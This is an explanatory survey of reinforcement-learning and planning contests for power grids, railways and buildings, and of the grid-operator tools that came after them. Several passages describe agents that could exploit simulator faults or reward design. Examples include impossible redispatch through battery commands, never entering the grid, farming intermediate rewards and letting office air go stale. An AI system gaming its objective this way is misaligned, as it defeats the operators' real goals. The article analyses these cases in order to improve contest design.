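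Grid2Op had a fault in how it handled redispatch that an agent could have exploited. It sometimes accepted physically impossible changes to power plants' output, mostly after heavy use of batteries or curtailment, and sometimes rejected changes that were possible. A learning agent might have discovered that extreme battery commands allowed it to make impossible changes. The developers fixed the fault in version 1.7.0, before the 2022 contest introduced batteries, and expected that contest to run on version 1.7.1.

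The scoring programs had errors too. Version 1.7.0 corrected a mix-up between megawatts and megawatt-hours in the cost formula. The error also affected the Grid2Op programs that compute the 2020 and 2021 scores. Even if the contest servers ran the same code, an error that multiplied every cost by the same factor would not have changed the results, because the contests compared each agent's cost with reference costs. Version 1.7.2 corrected what the developers called a slight bug in the redispatch cost for 2022. The notes do not mention any effect on the rankings.

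In 2021 the developers also made the environment harder to tamper with. Version 1.5.0 stopped users from changing its settings in the middle of a scenario, and version 1.5.1 added protection for the objects that define which actions an agent can take and what it can observe. Neither entry in the release notes indicates whether anyone had tried to misuse these settings or objects. Release notes list repairs and not the people who benefited from the flaws, so they are weak evidence that no contestant ever did. An agent trained on millions of simulated steps could also have learned to depend on an error that neither its creators nor the organizers had noticed.

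## Train dispatching and building energy competitions

The best agents in the grid contests combined learning with search. In the 2020 edition of Flatland, the train-dispatching contest of SBB and AIcrowd, a program that only searched beat every learned agent by a wide margin. *Flatland Competition 2020* (Laurent, Watson and colleagues, 2021) describes that edition in detail. The organizers accepted both reinforcement learning and conventional planning methods, and hoped each side would borrow from the other.

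### Trains on a grid of cells

Each scenario is a randomly generated rail network. A train waits outside the grid until the agent sends it in, and disappears when it reaches its target station. Trains cannot reverse, so two trains that meet head-on block each other until the scenario ends. Other trains that need the same track can get stuck behind this deadlock.

At the highest breakdown setting, a train had a 0.4 percent chance of breaking down at each step, and each breakdown lasted 20 to 50 steps. The agent could see how many steps were left in a breakdown, but not how likely breakdowns were.

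Small mistakes can have large consequences when they cause deadlocks. *Improving Sample Efficiency and Multi-Agent Communication in RL-based Train Rescheduling* (Roost, Meier and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of ten trains that each choose the best action 90 percent of the time. The chance that at least one chooses a worse action is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The paper's learned agent came sixth of 32 in the second round of the 2019 contest, although only 29.1 percent of its trains arrived.

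In 2020, the organizers gave every scenario a time limit and scored it by the trains' travel times:

time limit = 8 × (width + height + trains / cities)

score = 1 − (sum of travel times) / (trains × time limit)

A train that never arrives counts as having traveled for the whole time limit. In a hypothetical example, ten trains run between two cities on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, so the limit is 8 × (60 + 5) = 520 steps. If every train arrives after 104 steps, the score is about 0.80. If one train gets stuck and the others still take 104 steps, the score falls to 0.72. Delaying all ten trains by 42 steps would lower the score by about as much.

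An entry's final score was the sum of its scores on all the scenarios it got through in eight hours, so fast computation earned points. The scenarios became steadily harder, and the evaluation ended early if fewer than a quarter of the trains arrived in a group of ten scenarios, or after ten timeouts in a row.

### What the simulated railway leaves out

Flatland has far fewer rules than a real railway, and the 2020 contest was simpler in some ways than the 2019 one.

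| Feature | Treatment in the 2020 contest |
|---|---|
| Speed | Every moving train covered one cell per step. The second round in 2019 had trains of different speeds. |
| Braking | A train could stop at once in whatever cell it occupied. |
| Signals | There were none. The simulator simply refused a move into an occupied cell. |
| Passengers | There were none, so a full express counted as much as an empty train, and no one could miss a connection. |
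| Timetables | There were none. Every train's clock started at step zero and ran until it arrived. |

SBB's real network has more than 32,000 signals, according to Mohanty and colleagues. The competition's simulator had none, so one of the 2020 teams built its own traffic lights, which let only one train at a time into a cluster of switches.

Most of these omissions make dispatching easier. Another large simplification is that trains vanish at the station, so they never occupy a platform that the next train needs. But the ban on reversing makes dispatching harder, because a real train that meets an obstacle can usually back out, though slowly.

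A later edition, Flatland 3, gave each train an earliest departure and a latest arrival time, because punctuality matters on a real railway and the earlier editions had ignored it. The 2020 contest therefore tested how quickly entrants could get trains through rather than punctuality.

### Why planning won

Laurent and colleagues report results for the overall winner and three of the best learned agents. The last column gives each score divided by the number of scenarios.

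| Team | Method | Score | Trains that arrived | Scenarios | Score per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An_Old_Driver | Planning | 297.5 | 98.6% | 363 | 0.82 |
| JBR_HSE | Reinforcement learning (1st) | 214.2 | 78.5% | 336 | 0.64 |
| Netcetera | Reinforcement learning (2nd) | 181.5 | 88.1% | 229 | 0.79 |
| MARMot-Lab-NUS | Reinforcement learning (4th) | 127.9 | 66.4% | 230 | 0.56 |

The best learned agent reached 72 percent of the winner's score. Netcetera's results per scenario look almost as good as the winner's, but it ran out of time before reaching the hardest scenarios. A larger share of Netcetera's trains arrived than of JBR_HSE's, but it ranked lower, partly because it computed more slowly.

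The winning program, from the University of Southern California and Monash University, worked as follows:

1. It ranked the trains and planned the fastest route for the first one. It then planned each further train around those already on the list, as if no train would ever break down.
2. It picked a small group of trains, planned their routes again, and kept the new routes if the total travel time fell. It repeated this many times.
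3. When a train broke down, it held other trains back so that they passed every point in the planned order, which prevents deadlocks. It also looked for new routes for trains that would otherwise have had to wait behind the broken one.
4. In scenarios with very many trains, it planned only some of them at the start and added the rest along the way. This also kept the network from filling up.

An early version, which planned each train once and then kept the trains in order, scored 282.6. This simplest form of central planning was 68 points ahead of the best learned agent. Later refinements added a total of 15 points.

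Several features of the simulator helped the planners. Between breakdowns, trains followed the program's commands exactly, so a plan made at the start stayed valid for a long time. The program had ten minutes to plan before the first step and ten seconds at each later step. It also controlled all the trains, so it could search through their joint movements, and Laurent and colleagues attribute the planners' lead to this ability.

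The learning teams had the same access to the simulator's full state, but mostly gave each train a view of only the next one to three switches. JBR_HSE also trained on fairly small networks and warned that its agent might do worse on large ones.

Central planning is a reasonable way to run a railway, so the winner's lead did not come from a trick. Its exact timing is less realistic. Every journey on a real line varies by seconds or minutes with boarding passengers, drivers and weather, so a plan made to the second would need constant repair. The 2020 contest had only rare, long breakdowns, so its results don't show how well the planner would cope with many small delays.

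The learned agents also depended on hand-written rules. The leading teams limited how many trains could be on the grid at once and used the neural network to choose actions only near switches. In an experiment with 14 trains, Roost and colleagues found that the second measure alone raised the share of trains reaching their destination from 44.5 to 82.9 percent. JBR_HSE trained a separate model to predict whether a train would reach its destination, and at first released only trains whose predicted chance was above 92 percent.

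Contestants also had to design their training rewards carefully. Laurent and colleagues warn that an agent penalized heavily for mistakes may learn never to enter the grid. An agent given a large reward for an intermediate goal may keep collecting it and never arrive. Both behaviors raise the reward but ruin the score, which counts only arrivals and travel times, so a team would notice them before they hurt its ranking.

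### CityLearn and the timer

In the first two CityLearn contests, the organizers divided each agent's costs by those of a simple rule-based controller in the same buildings, so a score of 1.0 matched the controller and lower scores were better. In 2020, four teams reached the final ranking, with scores of 0.879, 0.967, 1.028 and 1.068. The winner did about 12 percent better than the controller, and two of the four teams did worse than it.

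Khattar and Jin (2023), in *Winning the CityLearn Challenge*, confirm that the 2021 scores have the same meaning. They also describe the controller, which charges or discharges each energy store by a fixed amount that depends only on the hour of the day. Of the top four teams, only Khattar and Jin's beat this controller.

The total score is the average of six ratios. Four describe the shape of the demand curve: how sharply consumption changes from hour to hour, how far the peak exceeds the average, the average daily peak, and the highest peak overall. The other two are total electricity consumption and carbon emissions. The last column below is calculated from the two published scores.

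| Team | Total | Demand shape | Consumption and emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khattar and Jin's team | 0.944 | 0.915 | 1.00 |
| ICD-CA | 1.070 | 1.107 | 1.00 |
| IDLab | 1.070 | 1.098 | 1.01 |
| Breakfast Club | 1.130 | 1.095 | 1.20 |

The winner beat the timer only by smoothing demand. Its consumption and emissions were, on average, no better than the timer's. The result is legitimate because smoother demand was the contest's main aim, but "5.6 percent better" does not mean a lower electricity bill.

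Three of the top four teams in 2021 may have learned to beat the timer, even though their scores over the full four years were no better than its score. According to Intelligent Environments Lab's *The CityLearn Challenge 2021*, the organizers banned pretrained agents. An agent had to learn during a single run of four simulated years, and its mistakes in the first months counted toward its score, whereas the timer had nothing to learn. An agent that scored 1.07 could therefore have done badly at first and well later. Results for the fourth year alone, for which the organizers also offered prizes, would separate early mistakes from lasting ones, but Khattar and Jin's table covers only the four years together.

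The conditions were more like those in a real building than the conditions in most contests, but they also favored agents that started with some knowledge. Every hour, the winning agent forecast demand from the average of the previous two weeks and solved an optimization problem that included equations for the tanks and batteries. It had to learn only 24 imaginary electricity prices, one for each hour of the day. After each day, it raised the prices for the two hours with the highest consumption and slightly lowered the others, which shifted the next day's planned consumption away from those two hours.

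Khattar and Jin also ran seven learning methods without such built-in equations in one of the climate zones. Their agent scored 0.962 and the others between 1.011 and 1.199. They suspect the others would improve with more experience, so the comparison is better evidence of how soon an agent can perform well than of which method is best in the long run.

A score measured as a ratio to a baseline controller's also depends on how good that controller is. For the 2022 contest, the organizers replaced the timer-based controller with a baseline in which the batteries did nothing, so the 2021 and 2022 scores are not comparable. In *The CityLearn Challenge 2022*, Nweye, Nagy and colleagues (2023) also tested two rule-based controllers on the new scale. Almost every entry matched or beat the badly tuned one, but the carefully tuned one beat the median entry.

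### Replayed data and hidden homes

CityLearn originally replayed the same energy data in every run, so a household that used 3 kWh at 6 p.m. on 12 March always did so, whatever the agent had done before. An agent that trains repeatedly on the same year can memorize that evening's demand. If it trains on only a few buildings, it can also learn those households' habits instead of a method that works for any household.

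The organizers knew about this danger, and in 2021 they scored agents on nine buildings that differed from the nine they had handed out. They also forbade agents to read the data files directly. In 2022 they used records from 17 real homes in Fontana, California. Contestants received data from five homes, and the organizers kept five others for the second phase and the remaining seven for the end. In the final ranking, the three groups counted for 20, 30 and 50 percent of the score, respectively.

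Testing on hidden homes affected which methods worked. The winning team, from Alibaba, combined an optimization program with reinforcement learning. It reported that learning found better solutions for the homes used in training, while optimization held up better in new ones. The fourth-placed team averaged the decisions of a learned agent and a set of hand-written rules, and found that the average did better in validation and testing than either alone. The second-placed team's final network had fewer than 200 parameters, and larger networks did no better.

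But only the homes differed between the three groups. Nweye and colleagues state that the weather, electricity prices and carbon intensity were the same in all three, because all the data came from the same place and year. The contest therefore tested whether an agent could handle an unfamiliar household, but not a summer with different weather, prices or carbon intensity.

The third-placed team, CUFE, seems to have benefited from this. It noticed that the solar panels of different homes produced power in almost the same pattern. According to the formula that Nweye and colleagues print, it forecast the next 24 hours in a hidden home by combining the values of the five public homes for those same 24 hours. If those values came straight from the public files, as the description suggests, the agent was using actual future solar data, which no real battery controller would have. The team also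 used a second forecast based on each home's own past and adjusted the mix every week, so part of its success would probably carry over to a new year, though the contest did not test this.

### The leaked homes of 2022

During the second phase, a contestant pointed out that an entry could take a more obvious shortcut by printing the private data and then crashing on purpose, which would make the evaluation server show the data in its error log. The organizers announced in AIcrowd's *Removal of logs from Phase 2 runs* that they had switched off the logs. They called the method an exploit and said they hoped no one had used it.

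AIcrowd's *Regarding use of Phase 2 data* reports that a participant voluntarily told the organizers that the private data had been used, and pointed out that the rules did not explicitly forbid this. The organizers disqualified the entries concerned. Another team had already asked them, in the forum post *Concern about the Competition of NeurIPS 2022 CityLearn Challenge* (2022), to ban the leaked data from the final entries and require the winners to publish their training code.

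The leak probably did limited damage to the final ranking. It concerned the five homes of the second phase, which carried 30 percent of the weight, and the seven homes of the last phase came later. The organizers also reviewed the code of prize contenders to check that no one had trained on leaked data. Such a review can miss violations, since confirming which data produced a trained network's parameters requires repeating the training.

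### The software faults of 2023

CityLearn became more realistic and complicated in 2023. NeurIPS's *The CityLearn Challenge 2023* (2023) describes a new dataset drawn from a US database of building energy use. The organizers also added power outages. Winners again had to do well on hidden homes. According to AIcrowd's *Important Updates for Phase II of CityLearn Challenge 2023* (2023), the public ranking used three buildings, and the private ranking, which decided the prizes, used six.

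The new version of the simulator no longer had to guarantee comfort. *CityLearn v2* (Nweye, Kaspar and colleagues, 2024) explains that an agent can now turn down a heat pump, and a neural network then predicts the indoor temperature from the weather, the heating or cooling supplied, and the number of people at home. An agent might now exploit the simulator by finding unusual settings for which the network wrongly predicts a pleasant temperature, although there is no report that one did.

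*Applications in CityLearn Gym Environment for Multi-Objective Control Benchmarking in Grid-Interactive Buildings* (Nweye and Nagy, 2024) describes how CityLearn can generate outages from a utility's reliability statistics. If customers lose power twice a year on average, each day has a 2 in 365 chance of an outage. The simulator then draws a random starting hour and duration. Except during outages, the simulated grid supplies unlimited power, so an agent cannot overload the local lines.

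During the second phase, contestants found errors in the software. AIcrowd's *[BUG FIX] Update your environment to CityLearn==2.1b12* (2023) lists three:

- The simulator applied the charging loss to all the energy in a battery or hot-water tank instead of only the energy being added. Suppose a battery holds 10 kWh, the agent adds 2 kWh, and 10 percent is lost in charging. The battery should then hold 11.8 kWh, but the faulty version would give 10.8.
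- The measure of unmet demand during outages also included hours without an outage. This made the figures far too low, and low figures meant a good score.
- When an agent tried to put more heat or cold into a tank than it could hold, the simulator still charged for the electricity that the excess would have needed. This error was older than the 2023 contest.

The errors affected the track in which agents controlled buildings, but not the separate forecasting track. The organizers corrected the errors and announced that they would rerun all second-phase entries by 23 October 2023.

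Three contestants were thanked in the announcement for reporting the faults, and nothing in it suggests that anyone exploited them. The first and third errors made stores look worse than they were, so an agent could gain only by using them less. The second made results look better than they were, but it came from how the organizers calculated the score, not from anything special an agent did. These were ordinary errors, and running the old entries on the corrected software was the right way to find out whether any agent had come to depend on them. Nweye and colleagues had drawn a related lesson from the 2022 contest and recommended using the first phase only to test the software, not to rank anyone.

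### The Smart Buildings Challenge

A new contest focuses on controlling unfamiliar buildings. Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Smart Buildings Challenge* that most control systems work well only in the building they were developed for, and that tuning a system for each building is too expensive. They want one agent that can run a building it has never seen, given the floor plan and a list of equipment. The final deadline is 15 January 2027, so there are no final results yet.

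The contest covers heating, ventilation and air conditioning in office buildings. A random generator varies the number of floors, layout, materials, number of occupants and arrangement of the air-handling units, which blow heated or cooled air to groups of rooms. Contestants receive 30 combinations of six buildings and weather from five places, and may generate any number of additional buildings. The organizers test entries on six other buildings with weather from five other places. Entries must therefore handle unfamiliar weather, unlike in the 2022 CityLearn contest, where the hidden homes shared their weather with the public ones.

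The agent makes a decision every five minutes for 30 days. In a building with four air-handling units and 30 zones, it controls five on-off switches and 74 continuous settings, such as air temperatures and the positions of dampers. The reward at each step is

r = 0.6 × comfort − 0.2 × energy cost − 0.2 × carbon emissions

The comfort score is zero when every occupied zone has an acceptable temperature and negative otherwise. The penalty grows in proportion to the deviation up to 5 °C and faster after that, with no upper limit, so an agent cannot make up for an overheated office by saving energy. The ranking uses the average size of the loss and, unlike CityLearn's early scores, does not depend on a reference controller.

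In the simulator, an air-handling unit that is running must maintain a minimum air pressure and may recirculate at most 70 percent of the air, and the dampers never close completely. Goldfeder and colleagues think these limits prevent agents from cheating by shutting off all the air to save energy. But an agent can still switch off entire units, and the reward measures temperature but not air quality. In mild weather, an agent could perhaps let the air in a full office go stale for a few hours with little loss of reward, which would be an exploit in the strict sense.

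Entries must also run without network access, and the organizers search the code for stored details of particular buildings. An entry may run for at most ten times as long as a simple on-off controller, so that no one can win through lengthy planning during the test. This limit restricts the kind of search that helped greatly in the grid contests and won Flatland.

The hidden buildings still come from the same generator as the public ones, with the same ranges for every property. A good result would show that an agent can handle new artificial buildings of the same kind. Real buildings also have stuck dampers and badly calibrated sensors, which the simulator's description does not mention. The organizers plan live trials at four partner sites after the contest and will invite the top teams to take part, though contestants will never control the equipment directly.

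### Exploits in the two fields

The railway and building contests have different weaknesses under the test of removing a difference between simulator and reality and rerunning the agent. The main problem with Flatland, the railway contest, is weak transfer to real railways. Its winner solved a simplified version of the dispatcher's task, and adding timetables or braking distances would reduce its advantage but not necessarily remove it.

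Flatland gave agents the exact length of each breakdown, which a dispatcher rarely has. According to the winner's development record, the early version that scored 282.6 planned as if there were no breakdowns and then only kept the trains in order, which works however long a breakdown lasts. Replanning around breakdowns added less than three points, so knowing their length may have helped a little, but it cannot explain a lead of more than 80 points over the best learned agent.

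The clearest exploit in either field was the use of leaked data in 2022, for which a person rather than a learning agent was responsible. The advantage from the leaked data would disappear in any other home. CUFE's apparent use of next-day solar data had a similar effect, although the team worked with files that the organizers had given to everyone.

Building contests were more exposed to shortcuts such as memorization because they had little data. Flatland's generator can produce any number of networks, and the organizers kept the test networks secret, so contestants had little to gain from memorizing. CityLearn depended on a small number of recorded or simulated buildings, and each one lost much of its value as a test once it became public. The Smart Buildings Challenge has also adopted a generator, which makes memorizing pointless, but the generated buildings are less realistic than the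 17 homes in Fontana.

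## What has reached real operators

The contests have influenced real control rooms mainly through people, software and ideas. The best-documented tool with ties to L2RPN is GridOptions, a program that suggests switching plans to operators at TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid. GridOptions contains no learned agent, and people make every decision. Other grid companies have related tools at different stages.

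| System | Where | Method | Who decides | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridOptions | TenneT, Netherlands | Search through switching plans | Operators | In a control room, but still in early development in 2025 |
| ToOp | Elia Group, Belgium and Germany | Search on graphics processors | Operators | Open-source software; demonstration in September 2026 |
| AINETUS | AI4REALNET, with RTE and TenneT | Several methods, including reinforcement learning | Operators | Project tests until March 2027 |
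| Optimizer Autopilot | Swissgrid, Switzerland | AI forecasts and automatic choice of reserves | The software, under supervision | In operation since 2025 |

### How GridOptions finds a plan

Every evening, TenneT's operators check whether the grid will be secure the next day. GridOptions supports this check for part of the 110 kV network, where cheap land has attracted many solar parks and the lines have little capacity to spare. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues (2024), in *GridOptions Tool*, describe how the program works:

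1. It calculates the line loadings for every permitted combination of substation configurations at each time step of the day, both with all equipment in service and after each single failure. To save time, it uses an approximation called DC load flow, which ignores energy losses and differences in voltage.
2. It selects configurations that stay within the limits for many hours in a row. It takes the longest-lasting one first, then looks for others that cover the hours with the fewest options.
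3. It links these configurations into a graph, in which every move from one time step to the next has a cost. The cost is a weighted sum of line loading and switching effort. A standard shortest-path method finds the cheapest route through the day, and the program repeats this with many random sets of weights.
4. It groups similar plans and keeps 20 to 30 that differ from one another.
5. TenneT's regular grid software recalculates these plans with the full alternating-current equations, again including single failures. The operators see the results on a dashboard.

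The random weights produce plans that suit different preferences. Suppose one plan keeps the same configuration all day and has a highest loading of 0.97 after a failure, while another switches twice and lowers that to 0.88. The first plan scores better when switching has a high weight, and the second when loading does. GridOptions shows both, so the operator can decide whether the extra margin is worth the two switches.

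In its first deployment, the tool ran only the last step each day, checking a fixed shortlist of plans given to operators against the next day's forecast. TenneT ran the search separately on past days and expected to revise the shortlist about once a month, after discussing new plans with the operators. A full search every evening would have taken too long, since operators could wait only about an hour for results. It would also have overloaded them with new plans, because they have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it.

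### What the 10 to 20 percent means

Viebahn and colleagues report that simple plans often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent. A reduction of 15 percent would bring a line from 1.15 times its limit to 0.98 times. On one day they present, switching two substations in the morning removed the overloads in all but one time step.

These results are the developers' own calculations, and they don't compare the real grid with and without the tool. The paper doesn't report how many days the range is based on, how often operators followed a plan, or how much redispatch this saved. The 10 to 20 percent refers to line loading, not congestion costs.

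The area is also small. Viebahn and colleagues count nine controllable substations, while de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, count eight. De Jong and colleagues add that the tool can only be used for planning a day ahead because the calculation takes so long, and that grid operators in general still make very little use of topology actions.

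For the design thesis *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) watched eight TenneT operators in the control room over two half shifts and found that they compared GridOptions' suggestions with their own judgment. Koster describes the program as at an early stage of development. The thesis is not independent of TenneT, since Viebahn was the company's mentor for the project.

Koster observed an overload that a day-ahead plan could not have anticipated, because the previous evening's forecast had not shown it. When a line's loading rose to 1.10, the operator prepared for trouble. When it reached 1.20, the operator used the control system to test two ways of rerouting the power, but neither helped enough. L2RPN agents train for sudden problems like this one, but GridOptions does not address them.

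### What came from L2RPN

Two years before the GridOptions paper, TenneT tried reinforcement learning on what appears to be the same part of its grid (Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues, 2022, *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations*). The team, which included Marot and Donnot, two of the L2RPN organizers at RTE, simulated a day in the near future with more solar power and seven controllable substations. The learned agent removed all the overloads by reconfiguring two or three substations, while a greedy program could remove only some of the overloading.

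The team argued for learning partly because checking every option would take too long. There were about 200 ways to reconfigure one of the seven substations, 15,000 ways to reconfigure two and 600,000 ways to reconfigure three. At one second per calculation, checking all 600,000 would take about a week for a single moment of the day.

GridOptions solved this problem with formulas that quickly update the flows after a line fails or a substation splits, so it can check all the permitted combinations in its small area. This makes an agent trained to predict good combinations much less useful. That is probably why TenneT could do without one, although Viebahn and colleagues do not compare the two approaches directly.

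The French consultancy Artelys trained its agent for the 2023 contest partly by reinforcement learning, and its staff also helped TenneT develop GridOptions, which doesn't use it. In its white paper on the contest, Artelys mentions that it was already building a tool for day-ahead switching plans with TenneT. Vincent Renault, Artelys's head of research and development, co-wrote the GridOptions paper and later presented the contest agent in *Trusted-AI tools to support operators in the Energy Transition* (Renault, 2026).

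Some of the same people worked on GridOptions and L2RPN. Both projects explore cheap switching actions and aim for an AI assistant for operators. The GridOptions paper cites RTE's work on such an assistant and mentions the 2021 alarm contest as an example of research on congestion. But its detailed list of software does not include Grid2Op, and it mentions machine learning only as a possible way to speed up later versions.

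Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. Viebahn co-wrote the paper, so this is partly TenneT's own claim. It also depends on a broad meaning of "AI", because GridOptions uses search and hand-written rules rather than a trained agent.

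### An exact planner for the same task

TenneT and Artelys have since continued to use search methods. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) tests a new planner on data from one very congested day on the Dutch grid. With the grid in its usual configuration, the worst loading after a single failure was at least 1 in every hour and peaked at 1.44.

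Between about 20,000 and 39,000 configurations were available each hour, so trying every sequence over 24 hours would be hopeless. The planner instead divides the day into blocks of hours during which nothing changes. With five switches, there are

C(23, 5) = 33,649

ways to divide the day, because the switches can fall at any five of the 23 boundaries between hours. For each division, the planner looks for the configurations that work best throughout each block. Once it had the line loadings, it found all the best trade-offs in less than three minutes.

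The best plans cut the worst loading to about 0.80 with five switches. Others got below 1 with a single switch. Every plan that did so kept the grid out of its usual configuration all day, which operators prefer to avoid. Almost 164 million plans were optimal, meaning that no other plan was better on one objective without being worse on another. They represented only 83 distinct trade-offs, a much more manageable number to present to an operator.

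For comparison, Groeneveld and colleagues ran an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of plans through recombination and random changes. With 30 minutes per run, it found no plan below 1. Someone relying on it alone would have concluded that switching could not make the grid secure that day. The study did not test GridOptions, so we don't know whether that tool's shortcuts miss similar plans. The results use the DC approximation and assume a perfect forecast.

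### Other grid companies

Elia Group, which owns the German operator 50Hertz, has taken a similar approach with ToOp. According to Elia Group, the program searches with fast DC calculations on graphics processors, checks the best results with AC calculations and gives the user several options to review. The published code does not include the user interface or the connection to a company's other systems. The agenda for LF Energy's September 2026 summit listed a demonstration that combined ToOp with software for redispatch and other remedies. These sources do not show how often operators use ToOp's suggestions.

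AINETUS has a more direct connection to the contests because it is the assistant for grid operators from AI4REALNET, the European project that also runs the new Flatland round. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) describes reinforcement learning agents connected to Grid2Op, functions that predict when an agent will fail, and an interface through which operators can adopt suggestions. As of February 2026, the project planned to combine these parts that April in a test installation on a virtual machine at RTE. Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that one of the project's two use cases for the transmission grid covers moving the assistant from simulation to real operation.

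In China, researchers from a State Grid institute that had entered the first L2RPN contest brought reinforcement learning into a control center for a different task. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype at State Grid's Jiangsu company that exchanged data with the control system every five minutes. The prototype adjusted voltages and reduced energy losses but did not reconfigure substations. The published tests used snapshots of the real grid, so they are closer to real operation than a contest is, but they do not show that the prototype routinely controlled the grid.

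In its survey of the field, *Network Topology Optimisation*, Britain's grid operator NESO counted 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States with tools that were partly developed and operational. But it found that current tools were used only in test environments or for limited support in control rooms, and that only a handful of operators had begun to introduce machine learning. No tool could yet handle line limits, voltage and stability automatically, accurately and on a large scale.

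### An autopilot in Switzerland

The Swiss grid operator has given software far more authority, though over a narrower decision. When production and consumption differ from the schedule, someone has to activate reserve power to restore the balance. Swissgrid (2026) reports that its Optimizer Autopilot forecasts how much reserve power the grid will need, chooses the cheapest offers and activates them without approval. Operators check the results regularly.

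The project grew out of several master's theses, and Swissgrid does not mention a competition. The first version only gave advice, and operators hardly used it, partly because it took too much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to help operators use it more, then automated the process. It put the system into operation between January and May 2025, although its *Optimizer Autopilot* page also calls this use a pilot application. Neither account gives figures for savings or errors.

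This history suggests that advising operators is not always the easy first step it is usually assumed to be. An operator who has to read, check and carry out each suggestion may spend more time on the advice than it saves. Automation removed this work, but the task suited automation because the Autopilot chooses among reserves that operators already activated routinely. Reconfiguring a substation, by contrast, changes the paths that power can take through the grid.

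### Railways and buildings

Railways already use software to support dispatchers, and most of it comes from the same planning tradition as the methods that won Flatland in 2020. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, whose team includes staff of SBB and the Flatland Association, say that SBB's Rail Control System provides real-time monitoring and routing options, and that Deutsche Bahn's automatic dispatching assistant aims to improve the quality and speed of such routing. They describe the work with several learning agents in Flatland as exploratory research in simulation.

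Bessa outlines a railway method that combines learning with planning. A slow program finds the best routes for a Flatland scenario. A faster planner then solves the same scenario, and training adjusts the weights on the planner's map of the tracks until its routes resemble the best ones. Because the learned weights only guide the planner, the method would fit into existing dispatching software more naturally than an agent that replaces the planner, but so far it is only an example on simulated tracks.

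*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports live experiments in buildings at two commercial sites, run by Google, DeepMind and the equipment company Trane. Energy use fell by about 9 percent at one site and 13 percent at the other. The team had to train the controller on the sites' recorded data and keep the equipment within its operating limits during the experiments. This evidence is older and comes from two sites, but it shows that a learned controller can save energy outside a simulator.

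It is not evidence for CityLearn agents, which control different equipment. The live trials planned after the Smart Buildings Challenge would test contest agents more directly.

### What changed on the way to the control room

GridOptions and L2RPN both look for switching actions that relieve overloaded lines. TenneT nevertheless changed nearly everything else about the task.

| | L2RPN agent | GridOptions |
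|---|---|---|
| Role | Acts on the grid | Offers several plans |
| Horizon | Decides every five minutes | Plans the whole next day |
| Computing time | Milliseconds per step | About an hour |
| Choices | More than 70,000 actions on the largest grid | Eight or nine substations |
| Failures | An opponent cuts some lines | Checks single failures in advance, including busbars |
| Final check | The contest's own simulator | The software TenneT uses in operation |

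Besides saving time, the shortlist of plans lets engineers study each configuration before they approve it. Bastianel, Ergun and Roald (2026) point out in *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* that engineers must examine short circuits and how the grid behaves just after a disturbance, as well as line loading. It is practical to do this in advance for a few configurations, but not in real time for thousands.

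Bastianel and colleagues tested choosing from a short list of configurations on a standard grid model with 118 nodes. For each of two pairs of substations, they identified the four configurations that were most often optimal and chose among these as wind and demand changed. In the model, generation costs fell by up to 0.147 percent. The saving is modest, but the method needs far less preparation than choosing freely among all configurations.

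Operators also apply the N-1 rule with some flexibility. Koster reports that they may temporarily accept a loading of 1.0 to 1.2 after a possible failure, knowing that the wrong failure during that time could cause an overload. Their judgment depends partly on how well a line can cool, since overhead lines tolerate more than underground cables. A program that ignored possible failures would be of little use to them, but rejecting every plan above 1.0 would be stricter than their own practice.

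Developers learn of some constraints only by asking operators. For *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed operators proposed configurations and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They turned the answers into rules for the software. TenneT's operators had similar requests, and the GridOptions dashboard marks equipment that they cannot switch remotely. Koster explains that even a routine switch may require a call to the substation, because the operation is loud and could endanger maintenance staff nearby. Grid2Op does not model these calls.

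### Why so few agents have arrived

The contests give limited support to the explanation that the record is thin because agents don't transfer to real grids. The best L2RPN agents failed too often even in the simulator, which is a good reason to keep them out of a control room but isn't evidence about transfer. TenneT's own experiment suggests that agents may transfer, since its learned agent solved the problem on a model of a real network, but the test covered only one simulated day and seven substations.

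The other explanation is that grid companies adopt new methods slowly. Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues write that researchers, outside developers and the companies' own engineers often work in separate stages and share little data or code. Operators also work in a highly regulated industry and must be able to justify what they do. Koster saw them check the software's results against other systems before acting, because they bear the responsibility.

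Artelys has given two accounts of the main obstacle. In its 2024 white paper, it wrote that the most important task was probably to design an interface that helps operators decide. Two years later, Renault highlighted the data an agent needs for training, validation and operation. An agent can face both problems, but a contest largely avoids them because the organizers provide clean data and no operator has to understand the agent.

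Renault's slides also show the difference in scale. One security analysis for European grid coordination has to cover, within five minutes, 10,000 possible failures on a 120,000-node network at each of 24 times of day. That makes 240,000 cases, not counting tests of possible remedies.

Grid companies do put new software into use, so caution and regulation cannot be the whole explanation. Swissgrid automated a real decision within months of committing to it. IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026) reports that TenneT has introduced its own platform for security calculations, which runs standard checks at least ten times faster than before. That figure appears to come from the company, but the example shows that a control room can accept new software when it speeds up a familiar calculation. In their accounts, the engineers also discuss data, interfaces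 and trust much more than liability or purchasing rules.

A third explanation fits GridOptions better than either of these. TenneT first needed help with a small area and had an hour to calculate, so search was good enough and easier to check. The main advantage of a learned agent is speed, which would matter more on a larger grid or after a sudden failure. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2024) measured this advantage on the simulated 14-substation grid. A program that checked possible line failures before choosing an action took 4.7 seconds per decision and completed 92.4 percent of days with random outages. A neural network trained to imitate such programs, with some of their simulations added back, took less than a tenth of a second per decision and completed 95.2 percent.

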